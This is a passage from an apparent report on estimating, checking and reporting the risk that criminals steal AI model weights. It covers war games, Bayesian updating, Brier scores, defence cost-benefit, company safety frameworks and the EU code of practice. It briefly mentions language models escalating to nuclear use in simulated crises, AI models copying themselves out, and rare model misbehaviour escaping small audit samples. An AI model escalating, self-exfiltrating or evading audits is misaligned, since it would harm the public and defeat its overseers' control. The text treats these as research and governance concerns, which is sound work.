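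|---|---|
| Both sides set their own aims | No war, though there were nuclear demonstrations |
| Red also gets new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red gets an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the aims written into a game rather than from a model's disposition. Others blame the training data, which they think contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. As League and Dawson acknowledge, their experiment cannot decide between these explanations because they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways: their players could write anything instead of choosing from a menu of moves, and had no set goals in the first two versions.

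Because these games are easy to repeat, researchers could test all four combinations of set or free goals and menus or free moves, playing each combination 50 times with each of five models, for a total of 1,000 games. The likely cause of nuclear use would be the prompt if it varied with the goals whichever model was playing, or the training if it varied with the model. An essay in War on the Rocks praises Payne's method, in which models had to reflect, forecast and then act in separate phases. But it says some commentators drew the sweeping conclusion that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation.

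Even the full set of 1,000 games would not directly measure how people behave. Suppose the example developer has a model play the role of its night analyst 1,000 times, and the model suspends the account in 900 of them. The 95% interval is about 88% to 92%, far narrower than human teams could provide, but it describes only how one model responds to one prompt. If the developer added a sentence to the prompt about the $50,000 that the last false alarm cost, the rate might drop to 40%, and neither figure would show what the real analyst would do. The study of nine kinds of cyberattack had a similar weakness, since its five simulated experts were all the same model.

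The developer could check the model by having human teams play a few versions of the game, using the model to predict their decisions, and seeing whether it gets both the rates of those decisions and the differences between versions right. If it does, there is some reason to trust it on a version that no human has played, as long as that version is not very different from the ones tested. AI players can also find contradictory rules, or moves that the umpires have no answer for, before any human plays.

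The objection that a model is a poor stand-in for a human attacker is much weaker when the attacker being studied is itself an AI agent, because the model's habits are then what the developer wants to learn about. The developer should still let the model act on a replica network, since its choices in a discussion can differ from its behaviour as an agent. The developer should also record the model version and the full prompt, because the next model may behave differently.

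### When a scenario is treated as evidence

A game can pass all of these tests and still mislead people who hear about it second-hand. Lawson argues that the news media treat scenarios about cyber catastrophe as evidence of the threat they depict. People reason that if serious organisations are rehearsing for a disaster, the disaster must be likely. He compares the AI companies' "day after" rehearsals to marketing, because the companies use them to present a story they want members of Congress to hear.

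The logic of his complaint is sound. If a company would rehearse for a catastrophic attack whether it thought the yearly chance was 1% or 10%, learning that it rehearsed should not change anyone's estimate of that chance. The rehearsal would be evidence only if the company would not have rehearsed at 1%, and even then it would be evidence of what the company believes.

In the scenario for RAND's exercises of the 1990s, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson compared this with the war between the United States and Iran that was under way when he wrote in October 2026, and noted that cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. That counts against the scenario as a forecast, but it is only one conflict, and it doesn't show that the players were wrong to say that someone in the White House should be in charge.

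Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important, and quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. The case for preparing is strongest for cheap measures that are useful in many situations. The example developer should put someone from operations on the night rota whether the yearly chance of theft is 1% or 20%, because the same person will be needed if the cooling fails. An expensive measure that only makes sense in one scenario, such as a shielded building, needs separate evidence that the scenario is likely.

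Readers can be too skeptical of alarming scenarios, because experts can also underestimate threats. The experts in the survey on computer worms may have done so. The median expert expected AI that could help many lone hackers write elite exploits to arrive in the early 2030s, but after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, the researchers found it hard to rule out that such AI was already possible.

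That forecast was about technology, so it does not show that experts underestimate break-ins, which also depend on how criminals and defenders behave. But anyone estimating how many criminal groups will have a capable hacking agent next year is partly forecasting AI progress, and should raise the upper end of their range in case that progress comes sooner than expected.

### Checking old estimates against later incidents

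The example developer can check how accurate its estimates have been only if it records them before the events. It dates each estimate and stores it with the exact question, the defences assumed and the evidence that would settle the answer. Otherwise, someone will remember a 6% chance of theft as a warning if a theft happens and as reassurance if it doesn't.

A year without a theft is a poor test of an estimate of 0.06 thefts a year, because a much higher rate would often produce the same result. Suppose the developer thinks the rate is either 0.06 or 0.6, with equal probability, and three years then pass without a theft. The probability of no thefts in that time is e^(−0.18), or about 84%, at the lower rate and e^(−1.8), or about 17%, at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the lower rate is now about 83% likely.

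This assumes that the developer would notice every theft. If it would notice only one in five, the probability of noticing no thefts in three years is 96% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one. Noticing none is then only weak evidence for the lower rate, which ends up about 58% likely.

A developer can miss attacks, so seeing fewer than it expected does not show that its estimate was too high. Seeing more than it expected is evidence that the estimate was too low, and any missed attacks would strengthen that conclusion. The example developer expected about four attempts a year by OC3 groups. If four were the true average, nine or more in a year would happen only about 2% of the time. Nine confirmed attempts in a year would therefore be good evidence that the best guess was too low, even if none of them got near the weights. They would not discredit the whole estimate, because nine is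 within the developer's range of 1.3 to 12.

The developer can estimate how much it misses by using its live tests. Its monitoring raised an alert in 12 of 20 trials, or 60%. If it discovers three real intrusions in a year, the true number is probably closer to

3 ÷ 0.60 = 5

The exact 95% interval for 12 in 20 is 36% to 81%, so the corrected figure could be anywhere from four to eight, before allowing for chance variation in the count of three. The corrected figure may also be too low, because intruders who escape notice are likely to be more skilled than the testers. A second search can help, as Anthropic found with its test transcripts.

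Forecasts of smaller events can be checked sooner. Besides the yearly chance of theft, each of the developer's specialists could estimate the chance that a supplier will report a stolen login before July, that the help desk will call back before replacing a security key in the next drill, or that testers will find an unlisted copy of the weights. The developer can score the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. An expert who gives an event an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% will score 0.25. After 30 or 40 such questions, the developer will have some idea whose estimates deserve more weight, but it still won't know whether the experts who did well on these questions are also good at predicting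 thefts.

Estimates are harder to score when the developer repairs the weakness they describe. If a specialist gives an attack through the help desk a 30% chance of success and the developer then changes the procedure, the attack's failure doesn't show that 30% was too high. The developer can ask in advance for two estimates, one with the repair and one without, and score only the one that matches whether it made the repair.

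Some scores will also have to change years later, because state-backed intruders often stay hidden that long. A break-in in 2027, for example, might not be discovered until 2030. The developer should keep its logs for at least that long, mark each "no" as provisional, and recalculate the scores when it learns of an old intrusion. Sharing results with similar companies would provide more cases, provided they all count the same things as thefts and look for them equally hard. Otherwise, a company that finds more thefts because it monitors better will appear less secure than the others.

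## Reporting the result and choosing defences with it

The example developer's managers have to choose next year's defences, but they didn't run the game, the trials or the calculation. They need a report that shows how far to rely on each part of the result. An insurer or regulator needs this too, and knows even less about how the company got its figures.

### What a report should contain

A reader who sees only the 5.8% figure can't tell whether it came from incident records or from three people's guesses. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to reveal and discuss their sources, because a result is only as credible as its sources. She also thinks anyone who decides to ignore a rare but grave event should do so explicitly. The developer's report has eight entries.

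| Entry | What the example developer writes | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will OC3 outsiders get a complete copy of the weights out within a year? | Whether the answer fits their own decision |
| Scenarios left out | Insiders, states, tampered products, sabotage, theft of know-how | Whether the figure covers the attack they fear |
| Players | Two hired testers and two engineers attacked, and the security staff defended | Whether each team resembled the real one |
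| Rulings | A die roll decided that no second alert sounded | Which events the organisers supplied |
| Source of each probability | 20 live trials for reaching the store, experts for the rest | Which figures rest on measurement |
| Ranges | 0.7% to 42% for the yearly chance of theft | How much the best guess could mislead |
| Dependence | No attacker has inside help, and errors in the inputs are unrelated | Whether multiplying the steps was reasonable |
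| Dissent | Specialists put the chance of a stolen login at 15%, 30% and 45% | Whether they know something that would settle it |

The last entry is more useful if it includes reasons. A manager who deals with the suppliers could find out how many of their accounts still accept codes by text message, but would have no reason to ask if the entry gave only the average of 30%.

### Two claims that go too far

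Suppose the developer's press office drafts this sentence about the war game:

> Our war game proved that letting analysts suspend accounts prevents the theft of model weights.

The evidence supports a longer and less exciting statement:

In one war game, a team with written authority to suspend accounts used it ten minutes after the first alert, while a team without it decided to wait until morning. Different people played on each team, so we don't know how much of the difference was due to the authority. The first team also suspended a genuine engineer's account by mistake, which cost $50,000 of training time in the game. We have since checked our rota, and nobody in operations is on call at night.

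The draft left out the most dependable finding, the gap in the rota.

The second draft concerns the calculation:

> There is a 5.8% chance that criminals will steal our model weights next year.

A better version would be:

> Our best guess is a 6% chance that criminals without inside help will steal our model weights in 2027, if our defences stay as they are. Our 90% range runs from below 1% to about 40%. We assumed for this range that each of our four inputs could be wrong by a factor of three and that the errors are unrelated. One input comes from live trials and three from expert judgement. A rough calculation that includes attackers with inside help gives 20%.

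This version omits the decimal because the range is too wide to justify that precision. The press office will like the last sentence least, but without it most readers would assume that "criminals" included people who bribe an employee.

### Comparing two defences

The managers are considering two proposals, with prices invented for this example. For $2 million a year, the developer could vet its staff more carefully and make it easier for them to report an approach from a criminal. The security team thinks this would cut the share of attempts with inside help from 20% to 10%. For $1 million a year, better login protection would halve the chance that a group without inside help obtains a login, from 15% to 7.5%.

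The model that separates the two kinds of attempt, with four attempts a year and a loss of $100 million from a theft, gives these results:

| Choice | Yearly chance of theft | Average yearly loss avoided | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.1% | | |
| Fewer inside helpers | 11.1% | $9.0 million | $2 million |
| Harder logins | 19.8% | $0.4 million | $1 million |
| Both | 10.7% | $9.5 million | $3 million |

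For the first proposal, the expected number of thefts is

4 × (0.10 × 27% + 0.90 × 0.28%) ≈ 0.118 a year

where 27% and 0.28% are the success rates with and without inside help. The login protection barely matters because a group with a helper on the staff doesn't need to steal a login, and such groups cause nearly all the thefts.

An analyst who treated all the steps as independent would reach the opposite conclusion about logins, because they would apply the improvement to every attempt, including those it can't affect. Halving the first step's chance of success would appear to cut the yearly chance of theft from 5.8% to 3.0%. That reduction would be worth $2.9 million a year, so the improvement would seem well worth its $1 million cost.

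The 20% share of attempts with inside help is only an assumption, so the managers should check how wrong it could be before their choice would change. Reducing inside help lowers the risk more than hardening logins does if the share is above about 1%, and it is worth its $2 million if the share is above about 4%. The experts therefore only have to agree on whether the share is above about 4%, which is much easier than agreeing on a figure.

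If the proposal cut the share only from 20% to 18%, it would save about $1.7 million a year, which is less than it would cost. The table assumes that groups without a helper attack anyway, but it leaves out other changes of plan, so the developer should redo the calculation assuming that attackers switch to the easiest remaining route.

Paté-Cornell argues that verbal ratings don't allow this kind of comparison when a limited budget has to cover several weaknesses. A consultant might reasonably have rated both stolen logins and corrupt employees a "high" risk, leaving the managers no reason to prefer one proposal to the other.

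### How much risk to accept

If the developer pays for the first proposal, the yearly chance of theft is still 11%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the developer's risk tolerance, the largest risk it is willing to bear, which can't be calculated from the chance of theft. Paté-Cornell would keep the decision-maker's preferences out of the estimate and use them only when making the choice.

Suppose two companies each face an 11% chance each year of losing $100 million to theft, and a supplier offers to remove the risk entirely for $15 million a year. The average loss is $11 million a year, so a company with large reserves might refuse. A company that the theft would bankrupt could sensibly accept, even if it agrees with the other about the risk, because safety is worth more to it.

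Mixing the two questions biases the estimate. If managers will release a model only when the risk is below 10%, their analysts have a reason to estimate it just under 10%. Analysts can also overstate the risk by making every input a little pessimistic to be safe. If each of the four inputs is 50% too high, the result is about five times too high, and readers will mistake the analysts' caution for a finding about criminals. The developer should write down its risk limit before it sees the estimate.

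The managers also have to specify which figure the limit applies to. In the calculation for outsiders, the best guess was 5.8%, the average over the whole distribution was about 11%, and the upper end of the range was 42%. Only the best guess is below a limit of 10%. The managers could avoid the ambiguity by requiring 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 10%, a test that the present defences would fail.

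The $100 million covers only the developer's own loss. A thief who runs a stolen model without its safeguards could also harm people who never agreed to the risk. The developer's owners can decide how much of their own money to risk, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### What companies have promised

Many leading AI companies have frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most risk management was voluntary at that time, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

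AI companies' safety frameworks contain little that would let an outsider check an estimate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

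No company published probability and severity scores for its risk models. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantive outside checks on whether their security was good enough, and each scored 25% on that point.

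These scores measure written promises, so a company with good security and a vague document would score badly. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework that came third. They also looked for a risk tolerance stated as the product of severity and probability, the measure that Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A separate limit for each size of loss would be better.

The review scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten. According to Anthropic's log of changes, that version had excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders under a state's influence, from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. A company may have good reasons for such an exclusion, but readers need to be told about it. In the example developer's model, excluding thefts that involve inside help leaves out 96% of all thefts.

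Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. The company replaced that approach in February 2026. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the threats considered, the evidence, the protections, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The policy does not require the reports to include numerical probabilities.

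For more dangerous models, the policy recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, but as an industry-wide goal that Anthropic cannot commit to meeting alone. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies pause, careless ones will set the pace. That may be true, but outsiders have less to enforce when a promise depends on competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another's could all lower their standards. As a partial safeguard, the policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge risks that are high in absolute terms, and requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors.

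### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers the most advanced models, and the drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter concerns large-scale harm to the public rather than a company's own losses.

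Companies that sign the code must develop scenarios, model how each harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity with state-of-the-art methods. The estimate can be a number or a category such as "moderate". When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including the chance that protections fail. They must also tell the EU's AI Office what conditions would invalidate their justification. The example developer could usefully include such conditions in its own report, since its estimate would no longer apply if someone removed the speed limit on the weight store.

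**Security goals.** Each signatory must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and criminals from outside. The code describes the outsiders in almost the same terms that RAND uses for OC3, but treats insiders separately, along with AI models that might copy themselves out. Signatories must also keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights. The example developer would have found its second copy sooner if it had kept such a register.

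The code's requirements for outside testing are stricter for a model's behaviour than for the network around it. Independent evaluators must test a model unless it is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. A company needs independent security reviews only if it judges that it lacks the expertise itself. The code calls for frequent red-teaming of networks "as appropriate" and doesn't mention war games.

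Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the code. It can evaluate models, restrict market access, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) covered OpenAI's account of how its practices match the code. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

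In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret the rules on who manages risk inside a company. In the code's model arrangement, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products. This helps prevent the wish to release a model from influencing the risk estimate.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to companies' findings isn't enough, because safety claims also depend on choices such as when to stop testing, which companies need not disclose as decisions. That choice mattered in the example developer's live trials, where a limit of ten hours instead of 40 would have halved the testers' success rate. The code partly meets this objection, since signatories must keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The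 public still doesn't see them, and Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices.

### What to publish and what to show a reviewer

A full report on the example developer's defences would help criminals rob it. Even the comparison of the two proposals is sensitive, because criminals could learn from it that their best chance is to recruit an employee. The developer therefore prepares two versions of the report.

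| Finding | Public version | Reviewer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Live trials | Four successes in 20, the 40-hour limit and the interval of 6% to 44% | Logs of every trial, with the accounts and routes |
| Nobody on call at night | A full account, once the rota has changed | A full account at once |
| Dissent over logins | The three estimates | The reasons, including the suppliers' accounts |
| Inside help | A statement that the main estimate excludes it | The separate model and its results |

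A useful test for each deletion is whether the passage would make something easier for a criminal. By that test, the passage about the unanswered telephone should stay out until the company fixes the rota, after which publishing it would only cause embarrassment. Giving every deletion a review date would stop passages from staying secret after the reason for deleting them has gone.

Under the code, a company gives the AI Office the full report, except for anything national security law requires it to remove. It also publishes a summary where the public needs information to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic's policy adds an outside reviewer. The company marks each deletion and tries to explain it briefly, and the reviewer, who has seen almost everything, then publishes an opinion on whether the reasoning is sound and the deletions are justified. The opinion also addresses whether any deleted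 passage matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the company, so the public can learn that a passage is important without reading it.

The reviewer must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the reviewer. But a full review is required only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and also omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's own leaders and its trust decide whether both conditions are met. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object, and since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review itself. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

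The example developer's reviewer should do more than read. They can put their own figures into the calculation, interview the specialist who disagreed, and choose which logs to inspect. The choice matters because a company could otherwise show only its best trials. The code requires at least five random samples from each relevant model evaluation, which prevents that but will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, the chance that five samples include a case is

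1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

A reviewer would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for a larger number, and a private reviewer should secure the same right before accepting the job.
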